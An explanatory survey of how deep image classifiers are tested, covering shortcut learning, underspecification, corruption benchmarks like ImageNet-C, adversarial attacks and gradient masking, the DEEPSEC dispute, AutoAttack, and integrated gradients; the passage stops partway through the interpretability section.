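# Testing deep networks with robustness, interpretability and neuron-level measures together

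## What is tested in a deep network, and why one score is not enough

Deep neural networks are programs that learn a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, from examples. Engineers usually judge a network by its accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. Researchers have added other tests because some highly accurate networks fail when an image changes slightly, and others reach correct answers from irrelevant details. Many of these are robustness, interpretability or neuron-level tests. A test suite is a fixed set of tests that engineers run on the same network and report together. Each property it scores is called an axis.

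### A small image classifier

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Each picture is a grid of 200 by 200 pixels, so the input is a list of 40,000 numbers. The network has three layers of 1,024 neurons each, followed by two output neurons, one for "star" and one for "moon".

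A neuron does very little. It multiplies each number *v* from the previous layer by a weight *w*, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*, the bias:

*u* = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

If *u* is positive, the neuron passes it on; otherwise it passes on zero. This output is the neuron's activation. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network with two inputs. It includes three neurons with weights (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1) and no bias. For the inputs 0 and 1, the sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1. Inputs to this network lie between 0 and 1, and the middle neuron's only nonzero weight is negative, so no permitted input can activate it.

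The larger of the two outputs determines the label. A standard formula, softmax, turns the outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the larger of these is the network's confidence. For example, outputs of 2 and 0 become 0.88 and 0.12.

The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly computes the gradient, which is how much the network's error would change for a tiny change in each weight, and then slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the error. Testers also use gradients, but usually with respect to the input, to measure, for example, how much the output would change if one pixel became slightly brighter.

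Geirhos and colleagues trained the network on 4,000 pictures of stars and moons, and it learned to classify them all correctly. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, was also high on new pictures of the same kind. But in all these pictures the stars were in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. When the researchers scattered the shapes over the whole canvas, accuracy fell to 51.0%, about chance, because the network had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead of their appearance.

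Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut. It works on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change. At least three rules fit the original pictures: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on pictures of the same kind can tell these rules apart, however many pictures it includes.

### What the three families measure

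In a robustness test, the engineer changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, and counts how many answers stay the same. Scattering the stars and moons was one such test. Other versions add noise or blur, or search, as an attacker would, for a tiny change that flips the answer.

In an interpretability test, the engineer tries to find out what evidence the network used for an answer. The usual tool is an attribution map, which scores each input feature's contribution to the output. For the star network, this map might not show whether the network uses a location rule or a shape rule. The rest of the canvas is blank, so the star's own pixels might get the highest scores either way. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) also notes that attribution methods can miss a network's sensitivity to geometric transformations.

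Neuron-level tests measure what happens inside the network. To measure neuron coverage, the engineer checks which of the 3,072 hidden neurons the test pictures activated. The engineer can also switch a neuron off and measure how the output changes, which is called ablation.

All of these methods look for faults on the inputs tested and prove nothing about other inputs. Huang and colleagues contrast testing with verification, which backs its result with a guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof that a property holds. At the time of their survey, verification required so much computation that it was limited to small networks or approximate answers.

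### The argument for joint testing

*AI-Compass* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that runs robustness, interpretability and neuron-level measures, and argues that a comprehensive assessment needs all three. The general argument for joint testing is that many different networks reach the same accuracy on the same test set, but differ in ways that accuracy cannot show and deployment exposes. If this is true, someone who chooses a network by accuracy alone is choosing partly at random.

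D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence for the first two premises in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many networks with equally good test results. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed. Clean accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so the networks were equally good for practical purposes. Yet two copies gave different labels to 16% of the test images on average.

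On heavily pixelated images, mean accuracy dropped to 19.7% and the spread grew to 2.4 points, more than twenty times the spread on clean images. On brightened images the spread was only 0.3 points, so the seed matters far more for some changes than for others. A copy's accuracy on clean images was a poor guide to its accuracy on corrupted ones, and accuracy on one corruption was a poor guide to accuracy on another. Testing 50 networks would have revealed a strong correlation but could have missed a modest one.

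This last finding matters especially for joint testing, because one extra test would be enough if all the hidden differences varied together. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that they do not in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. (The "Rashomon effect" refers to the existence of many near-equal models of the same data.) They trained pools of 100 networks, kept those close to the best accuracy, and compared their predictions and attribution maps. Measuring only one kind of difference would have revealed little about the others. Near-equal networks could give the same answer based on different features. Varying the starting weights often left fewer near-best networks than varying the order of the training data, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions.

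D'Amour and colleagues support the third premise with a medical model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random start of the final training stage, then tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. Performance varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. In two of the copies, confidence matched accuracy equally well on the four familiar camera types, but not on the fifth. A clinic using that fifth type would have gotten noticeably different results depending on which of the two it used.

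D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older problem, in which an irrelevant feature raises accuracy on the available data. For example, surgeons' ink marks around suspicious skin lesions reflect a doctor's judgment that the image may otherwise lack. The highest-scoring network must then use the ink, so every trained copy will share the fault. With underspecification, a sound network may score as well as a faulty one, and which one training produces depends on chance. More tests can then help an engineer pick the sound network, but in the ink-mark case they can only show that the data need repair.

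Larger models also have this problem. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six large models on multiple-choice medical questions with and without their accompanying images. On questions from the journal JAMA, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored almost the same with the images, 84.84 and 84.75. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell to 74.93 and o3's to 82.65.

### A classifier that was right for the wrong reason

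Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a network the same way. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from a collection of 112,120 images from a single US hospital, while those with it came from a collection of 408 images gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

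The network did well on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish hospital system. The drop revealed a problem but not its cause. Attribution maps suggested a possible cause. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the laterality markers, the small letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to tell left from right. The two sources used different styles of marker.

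A highlighted region only suggests what the network relies on, so the researchers swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's predicted odds of disease rose about a millionfold for the healthy patient's image and fell by a factor of nearly 280 for the other. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds for the healthy patient's image as much as the marker swap did, and none lowered the odds for the other image as much.

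DeGrave and colleagues also found a reason not to rely on the outside test alone. Even at new hospitals, networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, so a shortcut based on either could raise the score at both the original and new hospitals. In this case, the robustness and interpretability tests each covered a gap in the other. The study did not test single neurons, so it supports pairing the first two families of tests but gives no evidence for the third.

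*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that audits with explanation methods have repeatedly found similar hidden faults in otherwise accurate models. The Clever Hans of the title was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums.

### Cost, noise and doubtful measures

Running more tests takes more time. DeGrave and colleagues needed about five hours to train each classifier, and about a week to train each of the image-altering networks they used to cross-check the attribution maps. The human effort can be an even greater burden. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, describe the expert reading of individual maps as laborious and hard to scale. Manual inspection across all 20 classes of their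 data set also failed to reveal that a network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edge of the image. They found this later with a semi-automatic method that sorts maps into clusters.

More tests also bring more false alarms. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a skin-condition classifier and asked whether the copies differed more within certain skin types than chance would explain. Sampling noise could explain the differences for three of the four types they examined. The fourth gave a *p*-value of 0.03, but if the four tests were independent, at least one result that low would turn up by chance about 11% of the time. The researchers call these results exploratory. False alarms are even more likely in a suite with twenty axes.

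The most serious objection to joint testing is that the scores may not measure what they are meant to. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scored 326 image classifiers on nine properties, but it calls all its measures "merely proxies" and warns that measuring the same property differently may lead to a different conclusion. It left out explainability, partly because the score depends on the explanation method. The argument for joint testing shows that accuracy leaves something out, but not that any particular extra test captures what is missing. A bad measure with an official-looking number may mislead more than no measure at all, so each test needs its own evidence that it tracks a fault someone cares about.

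A better design sometimes makes the extra test less urgent. Geirhos and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture and so relies little on location. It scored 100% on the stars and moons wherever they appeared.

### Model, test set or explanation method

A score from a test suite can describe three different things, and suites often report them side by side. Accuracy on blurred images describes the model, and so does the change in output after someone switches off a neuron.

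Other scores mainly reflect the makeup of the test set. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of its images and the other in 1.2%. They scored their models by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A rule that ignored the X-rays and ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861. Their network reached 0.931, which looks much less impressive compared with 0.861 than with 0.5.

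*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a more systematic check, using networks that each look for one suspect cue. Image sharpness and contrast predicted the COVID-19 label in one public data set, COVIDx, but not in the three others. The medical questions used by Gu and colleagues differ in a similar way. Removing the images lowered GPT-5's score by 13.33 points on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and by 3.68 on those from JAMA. Because the model was the same, much of the difference must come from the questions.

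Huang and colleagues treat neuron coverage as a measure of whether the test inputs are adequate, although it sounds like a property of the network. High coverage means that the inputs exercised many neurons, which can happen as easily in a poor network as in a good one.

Explanation methods need tests of their own. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied two explanation methods to a network that plays the video game Breakout and had learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the brick wall. One method, which passes the output score back through the layers to the pixels, highlighted the tunnel. The other, based on gradients, did not. The first measures what contributed to the output, while the second measures what would change it. Insertion and deletion scores rate an attribution map by tracking the network's confidence as a tester adds or removes the pixels the map scores highest. Zhu and colleagues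 use these scores to rate a model's interpretability, but a low score could result from either the model or the map.

### Which tests need the weights

Engineers call a test white-box if it needs the network's weights or gradients, and black-box if it needs only inputs and outputs.

| Family | Possible with inputs and outputs alone | Needs weights, gradients or activations |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Noise, blur and other corruptions; attacks that send many trial inputs; attacks prepared on a substitute model | Attacks that follow the network's own gradients |
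| Interpretability | Covering part of the input and watching the confidence change | Maps computed from gradients or passed back through the layers |
| Neuron-level | None | Coverage, ablation and the removal of neurons |

A customer who can use a commercial model only through the company's online service therefore cannot run the third family at all and can run only part of the other two. Gu and colleagues worked within that limit, testing GPT-5 only by changing the questions and images and reading its answers.

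## Robustness tests: corrupted inputs and adversarial attacks

Corruption tests measure a network's average accuracy under noise, blur and similar changes, while adversarial attacks search for the worst case. A network can do well on one and badly on the other, so calling it "robust" tells readers little unless the tester specifies which changes it has to withstand.

### Corruption tests

The best-known corruption test for image classifiers is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs, in four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. Researchers should not train networks on these corruptions, because the test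 is meant to measure performance on changes that were not in the training data. In earlier work that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite, training on one type of blur did not help enough with other types.

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, hides an object more than extra brightness does. To make the scores comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older classifier. If *E*(*s*, *c*) is the share of images a network gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*, its corruption error is

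CE(*c*) = Σₛ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σₛ *E*_AlexNet(*s*, *c*)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, with scores for individual corruptions ranging from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur. SqueezeNet, which makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, scored 104.4, partly because it made 34% more errors than AlexNet on JPEG-compressed images.

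A network can lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate on all images. The relative version therefore subtracts the clean error first:

Relative CE(*c*) = Σₛ [*E*(*s*, *c*) − *E*(clean)] / Σₛ [*E*_AlexNet(*s*, *c*) − *E*_AlexNet(clean)]

Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 40% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones, and a newer network misclassifies 20% and 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%. Its relative corruption error is 40/40, or 100%, because fog raises both networks' error rates by 40 points. Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same in real networks. The mean corruption error (mCE) fell a lot from AlexNet to ResNet, but the relative mCE barely changed, so most of the apparent gain in robustness was a gain in ordinary accuracy. Someone choosing a network to deploy may still care more about mCE, since a 60% error rate in fog is better than 80% whatever the reason.

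Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, use the names mCE and relative mCE but don't divide by AlexNet's errors. By their formulas, the newer network in the fog example would score 60 and 40 instead of 75 and 100.

The weighting is also debatable. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur as often as they do in the real world, but the mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally. Snow therefore counts as much as defocus blur, even for a camera used only inside a warehouse. Newer test sets cover other changes. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes ImageNet-3DCC, which uses the three-dimensional geometry of a scene to make fog and focus effects more realistic.

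Hendrycks and Dietterich also built ImageNet-P, which contains sequences of more than 30 frames that change slightly from one to the next, such as a photograph sliding sideways one pixel per frame. The score is based on how often the network's predicted label changes between frames. It doesn't use the correct label, so a network that gave the same wrong label to every frame in a sequence would get a perfect score.

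Engineers testing a particular product may prefer a pass-or-fail result to a ranking. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, by Awadid and Robert, describes a procedure from Confiance.ai, a French research programme. The engineers first fix a type of perturbation, its intensity and the largest drop in performance they will tolerate. If the network narrowly fails, they may lower the intensity until it passes, so a pass is informative only when the final intensity is also known. The programme tried the procedure on tasks such as weld inspection, but the results are confidential.

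### The threat model

An attack result also depends on what the tester allows the attacker to do. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, describe a threat model as a statement of the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The capability is usually a limit on how far the altered image *x*′ may lie from the original *x*:

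‖*x*′ − *x*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*

The value of *p* determines how distance is measured. With *p* = ∞, the distance is the largest change to any pixel value. With *p* = 2, it is the ordinary straight-line distance, and with *p* = 0, the number of values changed. A common test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with *p* = ∞ and *ε* = 8/255. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to 8, which people rarely notice.

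Attacks may be white-box or black-box, depending on what the attacker knows about the network. A white-box attacker also knows about any defence the network has and can design the attack around it. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

### From one gradient step to many

A gradient attack leaves the network's weights alone and changes the pixels to raise its error. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss *L*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label *y*. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

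*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

The gradient ∇ₓ*L* contains one number for each pixel value, and the sign of that number shows whether raising or lowering the value increases the loss. FGSM moves each value by the full *ε* in the direction that increases the loss.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Each neuron in the first layer of the star-and-moon network has 40,000 inputs. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If random noise moves each pixel up or down by 8/255, most of the effects cancel out, and the neuron's sum typically changes by about 0.06. If an attacker moves each pixel by the same amount but matches the direction to the sign of the weight, the effects add up and the sum changes by about 12.5, or 200 times as much.

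FGSM treats the network as if its gradient stayed the same along the whole step, which is only roughly true. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *P*(*x*ₖ + *η* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₖ, *y*)))

Here *η* is the step size, and the projection *P* moves any value outside the limit to the nearest permitted value. If a pixel starts at 0.50, with *ε* = 0.03 and *η* = 0.02, one upward step takes it to 0.52. The next would take it to 0.54, so the projection puts it at 0.53. Testers often repeat the attack from several random starting points within the limit.

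PGD is also the basis of the most successful defence, adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacked images. The attack has to be strong. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* advises against testing with FGSM alone, because many defences, including a weak form of adversarial training, stop it almost completely. FGSM's inventors meant it to illustrate a point about how networks behave, not to serve as a strong test.

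Some white-box attacks, such as DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, look for the smallest change that flips the label. A tester can use one set of results from such an attack to work out the accuracy for every value of *ε*. Dong and colleagues recommend plotting the whole curve instead of comparing defences at one setting, because they found that the ranking of two defences can reverse as *ε* or the number of attack steps grows.

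### Attacks without the gradients

In a transfer attack, an attacker who cannot see the target network's weights trains a substitute network on similar data, runs FGSM or PGD on the substitute, and sends the resulting images to the target. This often works because an image that fools one network has a fair chance of fooling another.

Other attackers query the target itself. If it returns probabilities, they can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering one pixel value by a small amount *h*:

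∂*L*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ [*L*(*x* + *h* at pixel *i*) − *L*(*x* − *h* at pixel *i*)] / 2*h*

This needs two queries per pixel, or 80,000 for a single gradient of the star-and-moon network. Faster methods change many pixels at random in each query and combine the results. If the network returns only a label, the attacker can use the Boundary attack, which starts from an image the network already misclassifies. It moves in random steps towards the original image, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong.

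### What an attack success rate counts

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate sounds like its opposite, but researchers calculate it in different ways. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues count only images that the network classified correctly at first:

attack success rate = (images right before the attack and wrong after it) / (images right before the attack)

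Guo and colleagues count every image the network gets wrong after the attack, including those it got wrong before, and divide by the total number of images.

Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack flips 60 of the 80. Robust accuracy is 20%. The success rate is 60/80, or 75%, by the formula of Dong and colleagues, and 80/100, or 80%, by that of Guo and colleagues. A tester who divided the 60 flips by all 100 images would report 60%. If the attack never accidentally corrects a wrong answer, then

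robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate among images first classified correctly)

robust accuracy = 1 − share of all images wrong after the attack

Attack success rate and robust accuracy can rank two networks differently. Suppose one network has a clean accuracy of 50%, and an attack succeeds on 40% of the images it first classified correctly. Its robust accuracy is 30%. Another has a clean accuracy of 90% and an attack success rate of 60%, so its robust accuracy is 36%. The second network makes fewer mistakes under attack, even though its attack success rate is higher.

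The term "adversarial accuracy" can be confusing because Guo and colleagues use it for two measures that run in opposite directions. A higher white-box value means more errors, whereas the black-box value is the share of attacked images classified correctly.

### Average and worst case

Most test suites run several attacks and must then combine the results. Suppose a tester runs attacks A, B and C on ten images that the network classifies correctly before any attack.

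| Attack | Images it breaks | Share that survive |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 4 | 60% |
| B | 3 to 6 | 60% |
| C | 5 to 8 | 60% |
| Whichever of the three works on the image | 1 to 8 | 20% |

The average survival rate is 60%. But an attacker who can choose among the three attacks will break every image except 9 and 10, so only 20% survive. Reporting only the most effective attack would overstate robustness just as much, since 60% of the images survive that attack too. The tester has to count an image as safe only if it survives every attack.

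An average is reasonable for corruptions, because fog isn't chosen to make the network fail on a particular photograph. For attacks, even the 20% is only an upper limit on the network's true robustness. A fourth attack might lower it by breaking image 9, but no further attack can raise it, because an image that has already failed still counts as a failure. A low robust accuracy is therefore much more convincing than a high one, which may only mean that the attacks were weak.

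### The DEEPSEC dispute

In 2019 Ling, Ji and colleagues presented DEEPSEC, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It combined 16 attacks and 13 defences in one codebase, with ten measures for the attacks and five for the defences. Ling and colleagues concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google, disagreed strongly in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* (2019).

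Carlini's main objection was that DEEPSEC created its attack images on an undefended network and then reused them on the defended ones. A defence can stop this kind of attack, called a transfer attack, without being any harder to attack directly. In *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), an issue he opened on the project's GitHub page, Carlini compared such a defence to a computer that stores the bytes of each number in an unusual order. The computer would stop all existing malware, but only until someone rewrote the malware for it.

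DEEPSEC also averaged the results instead of taking the worst case. A defence called NAT had the best average on CIFAR-10, although earlier attacks had left it with lower accuracy than PGD-based adversarial training under every distance measure. Some averages mixed threat models. Carlini worked out that a score of 60% would then mean that an unrealistic attacker, who chooses a distance measure at random (*p* = ∞ half the time, *p* = 2 for 45% and *p* = 0 for 5%) and then a random attack of that type, would fail 60% of the time.

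Some of DEEPSEC's code was also faulty. DEEPSEC reported that FGSM succeeded on 30.4% of handwritten digits at *ε* = 0.3, but Carlini's version reached 66% on the same network. DEEPSEC's PGD attack succeeded on 82.4%, compared with 100% in earlier work. Its version of adversarial training used a network that was too small, mixed clean images into the training, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. This may be why a weaker form of adversarial training scored better.

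DEEPSEC published its results without error bars. Carlini ran its FGSM code 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. If another attack varied as much, a difference of less than about 19 points between single runs of the two could plausibly be chance, so many of the published comparisons could be noise. But the gap between 30.4% and 66% is about five standard deviations, which is too large to be noise.

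Another comparison went wrong because the two success rates had different denominators. DEEPSEC reported that, against the same defence, LLC, a one-step attack, succeeded 39% of the time and ILLC, its stronger many-step version, 16.3%. It had tested the defence only on images that already fooled the undefended network, 134 for LLC and 1,000 for ILLC. LLC therefore fooled the defence with about 52 images and ILLC with 163.

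Some attack budgets were also too large to be meaningful. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so with *ε* = 0.5 an attacker can turn every picture the same plain grey, and no classifier could then do better than chance.

One of DEEPSEC's developers replied to the GitHub issue. He pointed out that the paper had stated near the start that it assumed the attacker knows the network but not the defence. He added that adaptive attacks depend heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given attack is the best. He also said that the code could attack most of the defended networks directly if the user swapped in a different model file.

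He was right that adaptive attacks are hard to standardise, but running ordinary PGD directly on each defended network takes no special skill, and by his own account the software could mostly do it. Carlini answered that the paper should also have described its results as transfer-only in the abstract and conclusions. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper as evidence that defences work against white-box attacks. The reply dealt only with that issue, not with the averages, the faulty code or the missing error bars.

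Dong and colleagues accepted the main criticisms. In the supplement to *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, they say they used the original code and trained networks from each defence's developers to avoid implementation errors. DEEPSEC seems to have been abandoned. Its page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the last code change as 21 May 2019 and 15 issues as still open in August 2024.

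### Gradient masking

Even an attack run directly on the defended network can give a false result because of gradient masking. This happens when the gradient no longer points towards images that would fool the network, although such images are still nearby. Some defences cause it by compressing or rounding the image first, so a tiny change to a pixel has either no effect or a sudden one. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes each time it is computed.

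Very high confidence can also mask the gradient. If *z*ᵢ is the network's output for class *i* before softmax and *p*ᵢ is the probability after it, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓ*L* = (*p*ᵧ − 1)∇ₓ*z*ᵧ + Σ_{*i*≠*y*} *p*ᵢ∇ₓ*z*ᵢ

When the probability of the correct class rounds to 1 and the others round to 0, the loss gradient that FGSM and PGD use becomes zero. A developer can cause this, even by accident, by multiplying all the network's outputs by 100. Outputs of 2 and 0 become 200 and 0, and the smaller probability falls from 0.12 to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The network gives every image the same label as before, so it is exactly as easy to fool, but FGSM and PGD can't use the gradient to work out how to change the image.

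Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the gradient of a published CIFAR-10 defence was nearly all zeros, which made PGD ineffective. When they divided the model's outputs by a constant, the gradient was no longer mostly zeros and the measured robustness fell sharply.

Testers can look for several other signs:

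- A black-box attack succeeds where a white-box attack fails. The white-box attacker could have used the same method, so the gradient must be misleading.
- FGSM does better than PGD, even though PGD has many more steps in which to find a harmful change.
- Accuracy stops falling as *ε* grows. At *ε* = 0.5, a network with ten equally common classes should be right at most 10% of the time.
- PGD works best with very large steps. Croce and Hein saw this mainly in defences that mask gradients.

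A bug in the attack can cause the same symptoms. DEEPSEC reported an attack on handwritten digits that succeeded less often with a limit of 0.6 than with 0.2, although every change allowed at 0.2 is also allowed at 0.6.

Once testers suspect masking, they can often get round it. If a defence compresses the image, they can run the compression as usual but compute the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. If a defence uses randomness, they can average the gradient over many runs.

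Reviewers still miss these signs. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) showed that the published evaluation of SABRE, a defence accepted at the same IEEE conference in 2024, had clear signs of gradient masking. The cause was a bug in the evaluation code, and correcting one line reduced SABRE's robust accuracy to 0%. Its developers then added a new component, which contained a second bug. Carlini changed one more line, and robust accuracy fell below the baseline's. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, he notes that the paper's own figures were enough to show that the evaluation was wrong.

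### AutoAttack and public leaderboards

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to avoid the most common of these mistakes without tuning by the user. It combines four attacks, two of which are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD has a fixed step size, and a poor choice can make a weak network look robust. The improved version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2*ε* and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving.

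One of the two versions uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a targeted form of a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(*z*ᵧ − largest other output) / (largest output − third-largest output)

The new loss is a fraction whose top and bottom grow equally when all the outputs are multiplied by 100, so its value does not change and the scaling trick that defeats cross-entropy fails. On 43 networks, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy and 48.53% with the new loss. The best ordinary PGD left 54.84% with cross-entropy, so changing the loss mattered much more than changing the step size.

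The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes, using up to 5,000 queries per image. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10 points lower for 13 networks.

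They describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. No fixed set of attacks can cover every defence, and developers can tune a defence, knowingly or not, until it passes. The same caution applies to RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its scores are comparable because every network faces the same attacks and the same limit on changes to the input, but they are still only upper bounds on a network's true accuracy under attack. Guo and colleagues object that RobustBench and a similar benchmark, RobustART, measure only accuracy. RobustBench is also a software library, which researchers were still using in 2026 to corrupt test images.

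### Several corruptions at once

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, but a car's camera may face fog, glare and motion blur together. A network that performs well under each one separately may fail when they combine. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation. Three corruptions at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 216 combinations, and four give 1,296. The number grows further if the tests also vary the order, since blurring a noisy image gives a different result from adding noise to a blurred one.

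In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) try to predict most of these results instead of measuring them. If corruptions acted independently, a network's accuracy under several at once would be the product of its accuracies under each one. A network that was right 90% of the time under one corruption, 80% under another and 70% under a third would be right 50.4% of the time under all three. Arif and colleagues give a statistical test for whether pairs of corruptions act independently.

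The multiplication rule underestimates accuracy even when corruptions do no harm, because it counts the network's errors on clean images more than once. One network in the study, which detects objects in street scenes, was 82.2% accurate on clean images. Two corruptions that had no effect would each leave it at 82.2%, but the rule would predict 67.6% for the pair.

TestifAI measures the network's accuracy under single corruptions and pairs, then trains a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the rest. With three corruptions, it measures 91 of the 216 combinations and predicts the other 125. Arif and colleagues tested it on four image tasks and one language task, and more than 90% of its predictions were within 10 points of the measured accuracy. That figure overstates how well the method predicts new combinations, because it includes the ones used for training.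 In a harder test, the random forest estimated average accuracy over the 27 combinations in which all three corruptions were at level 3 or above, none of which it had seen. Its estimate was off by at most 10.9 points on any task. The method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the network than full testing.

This is accurate enough to find the conditions in which a network performs poorly, but an error of 11 points could easily change whether a network passes a safety threshold. Errors were larger and more variable for handwritten digits and traffic signs, where the combined effect of several corruptions was harder to predict. A fault that appears only when three corruptions coincide may also not show up in the results for pairs. Engineers would still need to test a driving system directly on the harshest combinations.

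## Interpretability tests: scoring explanations of a model's outputs

Attribution maps are meant to show what evidence a network used, but different methods often give different maps for the same output, so test suites such as AI-Compass, from Zhu and colleagues, score the maps.

### Integrated gradients

The simplest map is the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel. It fails when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function with one input:

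*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, as the neurons in the star-and-moon network do. The example function rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 its gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the input no credit, even though only the input could have raised the output.

Their own method, integrated gradients, uses the gradient along a whole path. The tester chooses a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The path runs in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, so every pixel brightens in step. The score of pixel *i* is

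IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

Here *F* is the network's output for the class being explained, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. If *F* is a hidden neuron's activation instead, the same formula scores each pixel's contribution to that activation. The integral is the average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value. In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. The input changes by 2, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

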